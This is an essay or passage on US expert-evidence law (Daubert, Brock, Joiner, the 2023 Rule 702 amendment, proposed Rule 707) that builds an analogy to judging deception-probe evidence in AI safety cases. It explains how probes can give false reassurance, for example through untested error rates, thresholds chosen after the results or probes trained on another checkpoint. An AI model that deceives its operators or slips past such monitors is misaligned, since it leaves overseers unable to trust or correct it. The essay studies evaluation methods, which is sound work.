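# Admissibility and weight: what passing a reliability screen shows about interpretability evidence for AI safety

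## What does a court decide when it screens expert evidence, and what does it leave open?

American law distinguishes the admissibility of evidence from its weight. Evidence is admissible if the people deciding a case may consider it. Its weight is how much it should change their belief in a disputed claim. Before a jury hears an expert's results, a federal judge checks whether the expert's method is reliable enough. Lawyers call the judge a gatekeeper in this role. Justice Blackmun's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993) set out the modern form of this check.

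The division is useful wherever someone has to screen technical evidence before using it to make a decision, including in AI safety. Researchers can examine a model's internal computations as well as its answers, and a developer may offer the findings as evidence that the model is safe. A regulator must then decide whether the method is sound enough for the findings to be considered, as a judge would, and how much they prove, as a jury would. People easily assume that accepting the method also settles how much the findings prove.

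Lawyers use a further term, sufficiency, for whether all the evidence together meets the standard of proof that the decision requires. In an ordinary civil suit, that standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which means "more likely than not".

| Question | What someone has to decide | Who decides in a federal jury trial |
|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | May the jury consider this piece of evidence? | The judge |
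| Weight | How far should this piece change belief in the disputed claim? | The jury |
| Sufficiency | Does all the evidence together meet the standard of proof? | The jury, within limits that the judge enforces |

The factfinder is whoever weighs the admitted evidence and decides the facts. In a trial without a jury, the judge is both gatekeeper and factfinder. Sufficiency causes the most confusion because judge and jury both have a role in deciding it. The jury decides whether the plaintiff has proved the case, while the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the plaintiff had. If no reasonable jury could, the judge can end the case before trial, during it, or after a verdict.

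### The Bendectin dispute

Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller, two children with serious birth defects, and their parents sued Merrell Dow, blaming its prescription drug for morning sickness, Bendectin. The company moved the suits from California state court to federal court and asked for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a case without a trial because the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. It relied on Steven Lamm, a physician and epidemiologist, who had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients. None of the researchers had found that Bendectin causes malformations.

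The families did not contest that account of the literature. They responded with eight experts, all with impressive credentials, who concluded that Bendectin can cause birth defects. The experts based this conclusion on test-tube and live-animal studies, similarities between Bendectin's chemical structure and that of substances known to cause birth defects, and new analyses of the data from the published human studies.

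None of this evidence reached a jury, because the trial judge applied the test from *Frye v. United States*, which required a scientific technique to have "general acceptance" in its field before a court would admit evidence based on it. In that 1923 decision, an appeals court had refused to admit the results of a blood-pressure deception test, a crude forerunner of the polygraph. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed with the trial judge. It objected in particular that the families' experts had produced their reanalyses solely for litigation and had not published them or put them through peer review.

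The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether *Frye* was still the law. All nine justices held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had superseded it. Seven also said what a judge should do instead. The Court did not decide whether the eight experts could testify, and sent that question back to the Ninth Circuit.

### What the judge has to find

At the time, Rule 702 let a qualified expert testify if "scientific, technical, or other specialized knowledge" would assist the factfinder. Blackmun drew two requirements from those words. To count as scientific knowledge, testimony must be reliable, meaning that the expert has good grounds for it in the methods of science. To assist the factfinder, it must also have a valid scientific connection to a question in dispute, which Blackmun called "fit", a term he took from another judge.

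Under Rule 104(a), which covers preliminary questions of admissibility, the judge must find by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that the method is reliable and fits the dispute. The party offering the expert carries the burden, according to the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a guide for federal judges. The jury applies the same standard to a different question, whether the drug injured the child. A judge who thinks it 60 percent likely that a laboratory's method is sound may let the jury hear the laboratory's result. The judge has not then decided whether the drug injured the child, and the jurors may share the judge's remaining doubt about the method.

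"Reliable" also has a special sense here. Scientists usually call a method reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it shows what it purports to show. A thermometer that always reads five degrees high is reliable in the scientists' sense. Blackmun noted this distinction but used "evidentiary reliability" to mean trustworthiness, which for scientific evidence depends on validity. The thermometer would lack evidentiary reliability, at least as a measure of the true temperature.

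He listed five factors to help judges assess reliability: whether people can test the technique and have done so, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its operation, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. He called the inquiry flexible and set no threshold for any factor. He also told judges to look "solely on principles and methodology, not on the conclusions that they generate", so testimony based on a sound method should pass the screen even if its conclusion is surprising.

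Blackmun illustrated fit with the phases of the moon. If a case depends on whether a certain night was dark, an astronomer who knows the phases of the moon can help the jury. If it depends instead on whether a man was unusually likely to behave irrationally that night, the astronomer's knowledge is just as accurate, but it doesn't help unless someone can show a link between a full moon and irrational behaviour. A method is therefore valid only for a particular purpose, and a judge who has checked it for one purpose has to check again when a party uses it for another.

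Chief Justice Rehnquist, joined by Justice Stevens, thought the majority had gone too far. He pointed out that Rule 402, which excludes irrelevant evidence, does not mention reliability, and he doubted that Rule 702 obliged or authorised judges to become "amateur scientists". He also wondered whether the new test covered technical expertise or only science. Later events settled most of this against him. In 1999 the Court extended the gatekeeping duty to all expert testimony, and in 2000 an amendment put general standards for reliability into Rule 702 itself, as Margaret Berger describes in her chapter of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011). A 2023 amendment, according to the National Academies guide, clarifies that judges should check that experts do not overstate their conclusions. Rehnquist's worry about competence is harder to dismiss, because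 a judge with no scientific training still has to decide whether a scientist's method is sound.

### "Shaky but admissible"

Merrell Dow had warned the Court that without *Frye*, trials would become a free-for-all in which pseudoscience bewildered jurors. Blackmun replied that the company was too pessimistic about juries and the adversary system. Lawyers can attack what he called "shaky but admissible evidence" by the traditional means of cross-examining the expert, presenting contrary evidence, and having the judge instruct the jury carefully on the burden of proof. These methods address the weight of the evidence, which stays in the case while the opposing side tries to persuade the jury to give it little credit.

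The sentence after that passage matters as much, though lawyers quote it much less often. In it, Blackmun wrote that the judge remains free to direct a judgment under Rule 50(a) or grant summary judgment under Rule 56 if the evidence for a position is too thin for a reasonable juror to conclude that the position is more likely than not true. This is a ruling on sufficiency, so a party can lose without the jury deciding anything, even if its expert's method met every demand of Rule 702 and the judge admitted all of the testimony.

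The National Academies guide describes a common mistake, which is to read "shaky" as an instruction to admit doubtful expert testimony and let the jury decide whether it is reliable. Blackmun had already required the judge to find reliability more likely than not. By "admissible" he meant testimony that had met that requirement, and he was describing how lawyers may challenge it. If an expert's method probably does not work, the judge should exclude the testimony before it reaches cross-examination.

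Still, the later safeguards explain why Blackmun could leave the screen flexible. If a judge wrongly admits a weak study, the other side can still cross-examine the expert, and the court can still end the case. Wrongly excluding a good study is harder to correct because the jury will never know of it. Blackmun conceded that gatekeeping would sometimes keep "authentic insights and innovations" from a jury. He accepted this because courts have to settle particular disputes finally and quickly, while scientists can keep revising their conclusions.

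### A jury hears the experts and the family still loses

Blackmun cited two earlier Bendectin cases to support a court's power to end a case when the evidence is too weak. In one of them, *Brock v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, the Brocks won at trial but lost on appeal. Judge Garza (1989) wrote the opinion for the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas. Rachel Brock had shortened or missing fingers and an underdeveloped chest muscle on one side, a condition called Poland's syndrome, and her mother had taken Bendectin early in the pregnancy. Both sides presented experts at trial, and the jury believed the Brocks' experts and awarded $550,000.

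The appeals judges overturned the award, holding that the trial judge should have granted judgment notwithstanding the verdict, which lets a judge overrule a jury when the evidence allows only one reasonable conclusion. They could not do this simply because they preferred the company's experts. A court testing whether evidence is sufficient may not weigh it or judge the credibility of witnesses, and it must draw every reasonable inference in favour of the side it would rule against, here the Brocks. Garza admitted that such formulas give little help in telling a reasonable inference from an unreasonable one, and that the correctness of his ruling "may be just a matter of opinion".

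The human data decided the case. The epidemiologist O. P. Heinonen had studied over 50,000 American pregnancy records. About 1,000 of the women had taken Bendectin in the first four months, and 63 of them (about 6.3 percent) had infants with malformations, compared with 3,200 (about 6.5 percent) of the 49,000 who had not taken it. The relative risk is the rate among users divided by the rate among non-users, and 1.0 means that the drug makes no difference. Here it was 0.97. The Brocks' expert, Jay Glasser, reanalyzed the same data, counting only limb reduction defects, and got a relative risk of 1.49.

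That estimate corresponds to a 49 percent increase, but it is very uncertain. Limb defects are rare, so Glasser had few cases to count, and his confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 3. A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well once one allows for chance. This one included a strong protective effect, no effect and a tripled risk. Garza found the animal evidence no firmer. One researcher had given marmosets up to 500 times the human dose of Bendectin's active ingredient, and several of the family's experts conceded that results in animals are hard to apply to people. In the Fifth Circuit's order on rehearing in *Brock v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, the judges said the Brocks' case failed because they had not presented "statistically significant epidemiological proof" that Bendectin causes limb reduction defects.

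Garza himself made a statistical mistake. He treated the confidence interval as if it accounted for other causes unevenly spread between the two groups and for mothers who misremembered what they took, but it accounts only for chance. The mistake did not help the Brocks, because their figures were inconclusive even when only chance was considered. It does show that Rehnquist's worry about judges acting as amateur scientists also applies to rulings on sufficiency, since those require a judge to read the same studies.

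Commentators have disagreed about whether *Brock* was a ruling on admissibility. Plotkin's (1990) law-review note, *Brock v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, read the case as holding the family's expert testimony inadmissible. Chief Judge Merritt (1992), in *Turpin v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, wrote that the Fifth Circuit had reversed "without ruling specifically on the admissibility" of that testimony. Merritt's reading is better supported. Garza expressly declined to hold that failure to publish alone made Glasser's conclusions inadmissible, and Blackmun later cited the case as one of insufficient evidence. The appeals court ruled against the Brocks because their evidence was insufficient, and it did not decide whether the trial judge was right to let the jury hear their experts.

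*Turpin*, the other case Blackmun cited, ended the same way at an earlier stage. The family offered ten experts from eight scientific fields. Merritt's court took their evidence in the light most favourable to the family, found it insufficient for a jury to conclude that Bendectin had probably caused the child's injuries, and upheld summary judgment. Merritt acknowledged that juries and judges across the country had reached opposite results on much the same studies, often from the same witnesses, and he could find only one reported case in which a finding of causation stood in the end.

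### The remand

The Ninth Circuit took up *Daubert* again in 1995, in an opinion by Judge Kozinski (*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1995). He observed without enthusiasm that judges "largely untrained in science" now had to resolve disputes among scientists about what good science is, and he asked in a footnote what standard makes an error rate acceptable.

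On reliability, Kozinski looked for objective signs that the experts had followed scientific method. The most persuasive would have been research done before any lawyer hired them, but none of them claimed to have studied the drug's effect on limb defects before working on Bendectin lawsuits. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal would also have counted, but after more than a decade of litigation none had published on Bendectin. The experts had only their own assurances, which the court would not accept. One expert, Dr. Palmer, was willing to testify that the drug had caused these children's defects. He had examined their medical records but gave no testable account of how he had ruled out every other cause, so the court excluded his testimony as unreliable.

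Kozinski excluded the other experts for lack of fit rather than unreliability. They had prepared their affidavits while *Frye* was still the law of the circuit, and he thought it unfair to exclude them for failing a test that did not yet exist. He wrote that some of them might be able to show that their methods were sound if they had a second chance.

California law required the families to prove that Bendectin more likely than not caused these children's defects. Nobody could trace an individual defect to its cause, so the proof had to be statistical. Limb reduction defects occur in about one birth per 1,000 without the drug. If the rate were 1.5 per 1,000 among mothers who took it, two of every three affected children in that group would have had the defect anyway, and the chance that the drug caused any given case would be one in three. In general, if the relative risk is R, the share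 of exposed cases due to the drug is (R − 1)/R, which exceeds one half only when R is greater than 2. The families therefore needed evidence that Bendectin more than doubled the risk, and none of their experts claimed that it did. The experts were prepared to say that there was a statistically significant link, or that the drug was "capable of causing" defects, but Kozinski held that such testimony would only confuse a jury if offered to prove causation.

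The formula treats each child as a typical member of the exposed group. Kozinski accepted that it might not apply to a plaintiff with evidence that she differed from the average, such as the absence of another known cause, but these families had offered no such evidence. He also acknowledged that a doubling rule denies compensation to some children whom a drug has injured, while a looser rule would compensate many whom it has not.

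The court upheld summary judgment for Merrell Dow. The families' counsel had told the U.S. Supreme Court at oral argument, according to the transcript, that their evidence would have been both admissible and sufficient under California law. But Kozinski applied California's standard of proof and held that the evidence was inadmissible.

The court excluded the testimony of Palmer and his colleagues for opposite reasons. Palmer's conclusion was what the families needed, and Kozinski remarked that it would easily have met the fit requirement, but Palmer had no method to support it. The others may have had defensible methods, but their conclusions were too weak to support the families' claim. Someone told only that all the testimony was "inadmissible" would probably assume that all of it was junk, but the court did not find that.

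### When courts merge admissibility and sufficiency

Berger discusses this problem in the Federal Judicial Center manual under the heading "Conflating Admissibility with Sufficiency". She reads Blackmun as treating the two questions separately, with admissibility first. Her example of a court conflating them is the Supreme Court, four years later, in *General Electric v. Joiner*.

Robert Joiner, a longtime smoker aged 37, claimed that exposure to industrial chemicals known as PCBs had promoted his lung cancer. His experts relied on animal studies and four epidemiological studies. In the animal studies, infant mice injected with massive doses had developed a different type of cancer from his. Of the human studies, one found a somewhat raised cancer rate that its researchers declined to attribute to PCBs, another found an increase that was not statistically significant, a third did not mention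 PCBs, and the fourth involved workers who had also been exposed to many other possible carcinogens. The trial judge excluded the experts. Joiner argued that they had used a reliable method, pooling the studies and judging their combined weight, and that under *Daubert* judges should examine methods and leave conclusions alone. The justices answered that "conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct from one another", and that a court may find "too great an analytical gap" between an expert's data and opinion. They upheld the exclusion because the studies, singly or together, did not sufficiently support the experts' conclusions.

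Berger argued that even if the plaintiff loses either way, it matters whether a judge rules expert evidence insufficient or inadmissible, because the label determines how closely an appeals court reviews the ruling. An appeals court normally decides sufficiency afresh, but it defers to a ruling on admissibility and reverses only for an abuse of discretion. A judge who turns a doubt about sufficiency into a ruling on admissibility therefore shields the decision from full review, which Berger argued undermines the Seventh Amendment right to a jury trial. She added that this habit encourages judges to take studies one at a time, whereas scientists build up evidence until there is enough of it. She acknowledged that a judge undoubtedly has the power to end a case on thin evidence, and that one step is arguably more efficient than two.

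Her description fits the 1995 remand at least as well as it fits *Joiner*. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a disputed fact more or less probable. A sound study showing a relative risk of 1.5 has that tendency, because it puts the chance that the drug caused a given defect at one in three, while a study showing no added risk would put it at zero. The evidence is still insufficient, because one in three falls short of the standard of proof. Kozinski came close to acknowledging this in a footnote, where he wrote that other appeals courts had "conducted a similar analysis" when they found plaintiffs' expert testimony insufficient. His list of cases includes *Brock* and *Turpin*.

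He argued that expert testimony can mislead jurors because they find it hard to evaluate, so fit has to demand more than bare relevance, and an expert should speak "clearly and directly" to the issue in dispute. A juror who hears a professor say "statistically significant" may well take it to mean "proved". But a judge can meet that danger by admitting the study, telling the jury what a relative risk of 1.5 does and does not imply, and ending the case if no other evidence turns up. The damage that Berger feared on appeal did not occur here, since the appeals judges decided as a matter of law that the testimony had to be excluded. The families would very probably have lost under either heading. But the merger made the final ruling less informative, because the ruling gave the same name to testimony with no method behind it and to testimony that might have been sound but did not prove enough.

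### From courts to AI models

Interpretability evidence about an AI model comes from its internal activations or computations, not only from its outputs. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between receiving an input and producing an answer. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those numbers to detect some property. To build a probe for deception, they label responses as honest or deceptive, record the model's activations on each, and fit a rule that separates the two groups. The rule is often linear, which means the probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products, and flags the response if the total passes a threshold the researchers choose. A lower threshold catches more deception but raises more false alarms.

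A developer may use such results in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer breaks a broad claim about the system into narrower claims and attaches evidence to each. Reviewers then have to weigh that evidence.

Suppose a developer runs a model through a large set of tests and applies a deception probe to the transcripts. No response exceeds the probe's threshold, and the developer cites this result in the safety case to support the claim that the model does not deceive its operators.

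A reviewer who follows the legal order starts with admissibility, asking whether anyone has tested the probe on responses outside its training set and whether its error rate is known. The reviewer then considers fit. Researchers may have trained the probe on a model they had instructed to lie, and it may detect those lies very well. But the safety case makes a claim about a model that misleads its operators without being told to. Unless there are grounds to think that both kinds of deception look alike in the activations, the probe's accuracy on instructed lies does not support that claim.

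Passing the screen does not settle how much weight the evidence deserves. If a deception probe flags nothing, the model may be honest, or it may be deceptive in a way the probe misses, and the reviewer needs to know how likely the probe is to flag nothing in each case. Whether the evidence is sufficient then depends on the rest of the safety case. Even a good probe result might be only one of several supports the claim needs, much as a sound study that finds a relative risk of 1.5 could be true and relevant but not enough.

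The comparison with courts is only an analogy, since *Daubert* binds federal trial judges, not AI developers or the officials who oversee them. The analogy is close in one respect, because the device in *Frye* was also meant to detect deception from a measurement inside the subject, though it used blood pressure rather than activations. It is looser in others. Blackmun was writing about judgments on particular past events, while a safety case concerns what a model will do once people rely on it. In court, an opposing party has every reason to cross-examine, while a developer's reviewers may have less time, access and motive. The law also sets the jury's standard of proof, but a safety case for a model has no default standard, and "more likely than not" would be a strangely low standard for the claim that a widely used system does not deceive the people in charge of it.

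## Which flaws should bar evidence, and which should only reduce its weight?

A judge who finds a flaw in an expert's work can keep the work from the jury or let the jury give it less weight. Blackmun's five factors do not settle which to do, because he set no threshold for any of them, and American courts have differed ever since on which flaws bar evidence. Most of the argument has been about two ordinary flaws, relying on too few facts and applying a sound method badly.

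In 2000 the federal rulemakers amended Rule 702 to deal with such flaws by requiring that an expert have "sufficient facts or data", use reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the facts of the case. "Sufficient" here means only that one expert had enough facts or data for one opinion, which is narrower than its meaning in a ruling on sufficiency.

These were conditions of admissibility, but many courts held that a thin factual basis or a misapplied method affected only the weight of the testimony, and left the opposing lawyer to raise it in cross-examination. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, amended Rule 702 again in December 2023 to stop this. In the explanatory note, the committee called such rulings "an incorrect application" of the rules.

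### Two standards for letting evidence in

Capra (2024), in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, described the mistake as a confusion between two parts of Rule 104. Daniel Capra, a law professor at Fordham University, has been the committee's reporter since 1996 and drafts its proposals.

Blackmun applied Rule 104(a), under which the judge must find that a condition more likely than not holds. Rule 104(b) covers facts on which the relevance of other evidence depends, and under it the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that the fact is true. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gave the example of a statement offered to prove someone's state of mind, which is relevant only if that person heard it. The judge admits the statement if a jury could reasonably find that she heard it, even if the judge doubts that she did.

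If a judge thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an expert had enough data to support an opinion, but that a reasonable juror could put the chance above half, the opinion would reach the jury under Rule 104(b) but not under Rule 104(a). The committee's note, as quoted in HCBA Lawyer's *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023* (2023), called the Rule 104(b) standard "more permissive" and said that many courts had wrongly applied it to experts. That standard suits questions such as whether someone heard a remark, which jurors can judge from ordinary life, but they may have no idea how much data a toxicologist needs.

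The confusion was understandable because, as Capra remarked, "there is language in Daubert for everyone." Lawyers who want a lenient screen quote the "shaky but admissible" passage, and those who want a strict one cite the footnote that sets the preponderance standard. The text of Rule 104(a) names no standard of proof. The 2023 amendment therefore put the standard into Rule 702, which now admits an expert's testimony only if the party offering it "demonstrates to the court that it is more likely than not that" the requirements hold. Furman reported that the committee voted unanimously in May 2026 to seek public comment on writing the same standard into Rule 104(a).

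Plaintiffs' lawyers severely criticised the 2023 change, saying that the threshold was too high. Many added that the change would alter existing law, under which they believed courts presumed expert testimony to be reliable. Capra answered that this belief was "the very misunderstanding" that the committee meant to correct. He was right about the law, since the Court had set the standard in 1993, but a threshold's age does not show that it is set at the right level. A plaintiff in an injury case often needs an expert to prove causation, so a judge who wrongly excludes that expert may end the case.

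Defence lawyers wanted the committee to list the decisions that had misapplied the rule. The committee declined, partly because a court that called a flaw a matter of weight might already have found the expert's basis adequate, in which case that description was correct. A court errs only if it uses that description instead of deciding whether the testimony meets the rule.

### Conclusions that go further than the method

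The committee also changed what judges should look for in an expert's conclusion. Capra traced the change to a 2016 phone call from Eric Lander, a chair of a White House science advisers' project on forensic evidence. Lander wanted the committee to publish standards for forensic testimony. When Capra explained that it could publish notes only with an amendment, Lander asked whether it could "change a comma" in Rule 702 and attach a long note.

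After a 2017 symposium, Capra concluded that forensic experts routinely stated their findings with more certainty than their methods could support. Courts had let a ballistics expert claim to be 100 percent certain of a match and another witness testify that a footwear comparison had a zero error rate. Experts have a reason to overstate their certainty. Capra quotes Judge Lewis Kaplan, who cited a survey in which 84 percent of lawyers said that an expert's adamancy was an important consideration in choosing one.

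Capra drafted an extra requirement that a witness must not "overstate the conclusions" that a reliable application of the method would support. The Justice Department opposed it, and other members feared endless disputes over wording, such as whether a witness overstates by saying that a driver "definitely" caused an accident. The committee instead made a smaller edit to Rule 702, which had required that the expert "has reliably applied" the method and now requires that "the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application" of it. The judge examines the opinion itself and excludes it if it goes further than the method allows. In the note, the committee told forensic experts to avoid claims of absolute certainty if their method is subjective, and judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

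### A disputed royalty rate

Judges who agree on the wording of Rule 702 can still disagree about a particular expert. In *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC*, a thermostat patent case, Moore, Reyna and Stark (2025) wrote three opinions for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals. A jury had found that Google's Nest thermostats infringed an EcoFactor patent and had awarded $20,019,300. EcoFactor's damages expert, David Kennedy, had testified that three other companies agreed to pay EcoFactor a certain royalty per unit, redacted as $X in the published opinions, and that Google should pay the same.

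The three companies had each paid a lump sum. Each licence opened with a statement that EcoFactor believed the sum reflected a reasonable royalty of $X per unit. But two of the licences, with Daikin and Schneider Electric, also stated that the amount "is not based upon sales and does not reflect or constitute a royalty". Kennedy's only other support came from EcoFactor's chief executive, who had not seen the companies' sales figures. Google asked the trial judge to exclude Kennedy's testimony. The judge refused in two sentences, telling Google's lawyers that they could cross-examine him.

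The Federal Circuit reversed by eight votes to two and ordered a new trial on damages. Chief Judge Moore wrote that Kennedy could have used the licences to show what EcoFactor was willing to accept, but that he had no basis in them for saying that the other companies had agreed to the rate. She insisted that the court was acting as a gatekeeper and not deciding a dispute of fact.

The dissenters thought the court was deciding a factual dispute. Judge Reyna pointed out that the third licence, with Johnson Controls, had no clause disclaiming a royalty, and that Johnson had written of "applying the rates" in emails during the negotiations. Moore would not consider evidence that Kennedy himself had not relied on. Judge Stark feared that trial judges would take the decision as an invitation to settle factual disputes "under the guise of" screening experts. He quoted the committee's 2023 note,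 which says that when experts rely on contested facts, the jury can decide those facts and therefore which expert to believe.

The majority's reading is hard to dispute for Daikin and Schneider Electric, whose contracts contradicted the expert, but it is less secure for Johnson. Stark said he would have joined the majority if he had seen the record as it did. He read the holding as covering only testimony that is undoubtedly contrary to a critical fact on which the expert relies. On that reading, a judge may exclude an expert whose own sources refute him, but a real conflict in the evidence remains a matter of weight.

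### A cause that the doctor had not ruled out

Peter Engilis sprayed the weedkiller Roundup at his homes in Florida for 25 years and developed a blood cancer. His expert, an oncologist, used a standard technique called differential etiology, in which a doctor lists the possible causes of a disease and rules them out until the most likely one remains. The oncologist ruled out obesity because a fact sheet prepared for the lawsuit said Engilis was not obese.

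Monsanto's lawyers then showed him medical records with a body mass index of about 33, above the obesity threshold of 30. He answered that body mass index was a poor measure, but admitted that he had never examined Engilis and "certainly can't say" whether Engilis was obese. He then argued instead that obesity does not cause this kind of cancer, relying on his clinical experience and an article he had found on Google the night before. The trial judge excluded his opinion, and since Engilis had no other evidence that Roundup had caused his cancer, Monsanto won without a trial.

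Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Engilis v. Monsanto Company*, Christen (2025) upheld the ruling and said there is "no presumption in favor of admission". The gatekeeper had to decide whether the oncologist had enough facts to support his claim, regardless of whether Engilis was actually obese.

Christen also said that an expert need not rule out every other cause. The Ninth Circuit had earlier accepted experts who admitted they could not rule out some causes, but this oncologist had claimed to rule one out without giving adequate reasons. A jury can weigh a gap that an expert admits, but an expert who hides one behind a confident conclusion risks exclusion.

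Courts have taken up the stricter reading unevenly. *Clearing the Weeds*, an article on the law firm Faegre Drinker's blog, reports that the trial judge in the Roundup litigation had once called the Ninth Circuit "more tolerant of shaky expert opinions than other circuits". In *Ninth Circuit Gets On Board With The Rule 702 Amendments*, Baird (2025) welcomed the Ninth Circuit's change but complained that the Sixth Circuit had recently overlooked the amendment. She was writing on a blog about defending drug and device makers, so she was not a neutral observer.

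### Two proposals called Rule 707

The committee has considered two unrelated proposals under the number 707. Capra drafted the earlier one to govern forensic witnesses during the work that led to the 2023 amendment. It would have required studies, done under conditions appropriate to a method's intended use, to show that the method was "repeatable, reproducible, and accurate for its intended use". The committee rejected it because it overlapped with Rule 702, left "forensic" undefined, and singled out one kind of expertise.

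The later proposal concerns machine output. Rule 702 already applies when an expert witness relies on an AI system, but it is unclear whether any reliability screen applies when a party offers the system's output through a technician who merely pressed a button. The proposed rule would require that output to meet Rule 702's standards. The committee released the proposal for public comment in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that the Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". Furman wrote that most commenters found the phrase "machine-generated" too broad, while groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union said that parties were already offering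 such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The rule is not in force. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it and revised the draft. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. In June the Standing Committee, which oversees the drafters, sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A conference with technical experts and practitioners is scheduled for October 15, 2026, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Even if the committee revives the rule, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it was more than three years from taking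 effect.

### Sorting the defects of a probe result

Suppose a reviewer finds a flaw in the result from the earlier example, where a developer's deception probe flagged nothing. The court cases suggest a rule for handling the flaw, although no court has set that rule for AI. If the reviewer can tell roughly how much the flaw matters, they should give the result less weight. If nobody can tell, or if the probe would have flagged nothing whether or not the model was deceptive, the reviewer has no sensible discount to apply and should exclude the result.

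| Defect | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never tested the probe on held-out data, meaning examples that it did not use in training | Exclude | Nobody knows the error rate on new responses |
| The developer chose the threshold after seeing the results | Exclude | The developer could have guaranteed that nothing was flagged |
| The developer trained the probe on another checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at a different point in training | Exclude | Nobody has shown that the probe works on the model in question |
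| The tests covered few scenarios | Discount | The reviewer can see which situations the tests covered |
| The detection rate has a wide confidence interval | Discount | The interval shows how uncertain the rate is |

High accuracy on the training data is very weak evidence that a probe works. A linear probe with 4,000 weights can almost always separate 1,000 labelled responses perfectly, even if the researchers assigned the labels by tossing a coin. A probe trained on those random labels would be useless on new responses, but only a held-out test would reveal this.

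The threshold problem is simpler. If the highest score in the transcripts is 0.71 and the developer then sets the threshold at 0.75, the probe flags nothing, however much the model lied. The developer can fix this by setting the threshold on separate data, for instance at the level that flags 1 percent of honest responses, and then reporting whatever the probe flags.

Whether to exclude a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint depends on whether the developer has retested it on the version it plans to release. Further training changes a model's activations, so a pattern that marked deception in the earlier version may not mark it in the later one. The developer can check by running the probe on known lies from the later version. If the probe catches fewer of them than before, the reviewer can see how much accuracy it has lost and discount the result instead of excluding it.

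A developer might collect 1,000 transcripts from only five test scenarios, which would provide a lot of evidence about how the model behaves in those scenarios but very little about how it behaves in others. Whether five scenarios are enough depends on the claim and on what better evidence the developer could have gathered. Christen made a similar point about doctors, whose clinical experience may be enough when a disease is rare but not when they could have consulted a large literature. Five scenarios might reasonably support a claim about a model that only sorts invoices. For a general assistant, five could be so few that the reviewer should exclude any conclusion about its ordinary use.

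Wide confidence intervals are easier to handle. If a probe catches 18 of 20 lies in a held-out test, its measured detection rate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 70 to 97 percent. A cautious reviewer can assume a rate of 70 percent. Glasser's interval in the *Brock* case was far wider, and the jury still heard his estimate, though it was later held to be insufficient evidence.

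Giving flawed evidence a small weight instead of excluding it is reasonable if the reviewer can say how small the weight should be. A probe trained on another checkpoint, for example, probably still carries some information. But the weight would often be a guess, and a developer has an incentive to argue for a high one. Exclusion is also less final here than in court, where a plaintiff whose expert fails the screen may lose the case for good. A developer can usually run the missing test and submit the result again.

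### What the developer may conclude from it

Once the developer has repaired the serious defects and the reviewer is ready to admit the result, the limit on overstatement governs what the developer may say about it. The developer may say "The probe did not fire on these transcripts," because that reports only what the probe measured. The developer should also give the probe's error rate on held-out examples, as the 2023 note recommends for forensic methods, so that the reviewer can judge how much weight to give the statement.

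The claim "The model is not deceptive" goes well beyond what the method can show. The probe may have missed lies in the transcripts, and the model might lie in situations that the developer did not test. A reviewer applying Rule 702 by analogy would bar the claim, even if every measurement behind it was sound.

Going from "the probe did not fire" to "the model is not deceptive" replaces a claim about a set of readings with a claim about the model's character. That is a different kind of change from deleting "definitely", which affects how confident the speaker sounds, so the committee's worry about quarrels over wording does not apply. Moore found the same kind of jump in Kennedy's testimony, where the licences were evidence of what EcoFactor wanted, but not of what its customers had agreed to.

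Reyna complained that the majority had apparently excluded all of Kennedy's testimony over one unsupported claim. A reviewer can avoid this by striking the overstated sentence and keeping the measurement. The developer may still argue in the safety case that the model does not deceive its operators, but the argument needs other evidence because the probe's results alone cannot support it.

### How far a stricter screen can go

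A strict screen removes unsupported conclusions and results that would have looked the same whatever the truth was. The remaining results are better evidence on average, so a reviewer has more reason to trust a probe result that passed a strict screen than one that passed a lenient screen.

Evidence can pass a reliability screen and still be wrong. Moore wrote that two experts in a patent case may start from the same facts, use different accepted methods, and properly give the jury contradictory royalty figures. A judge can admit both experts' testimony even though at most one figure is correct.

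Doubts about a method can also accumulate. Christen wrote that a party must establish each requirement of Rule 702 by a preponderance of the evidence. If a judge is separately 70 percent sure that an expert had enough data, that the method is reliable, and that the expert applied it properly, each requirement passes on its own. If the three doubts are unrelated, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent.

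If a reviewer demanded 99 percent confidence on every requirement, most of those doubts would disappear, but the limit on overstatement would still let the developer say only that the probe did not fire. The reviewer could be nearly certain of that without knowing how often the probe fails to fire when a model is lying.

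## What have tests of interpretability methods established, and what have they not?

Researchers measure how often a deception probe misses a model's lies by running it on responses they already know to be lies. The easiest way to collect such responses is to ask the model to lie, but a safety case mostly concerns lies the model tells without being asked.

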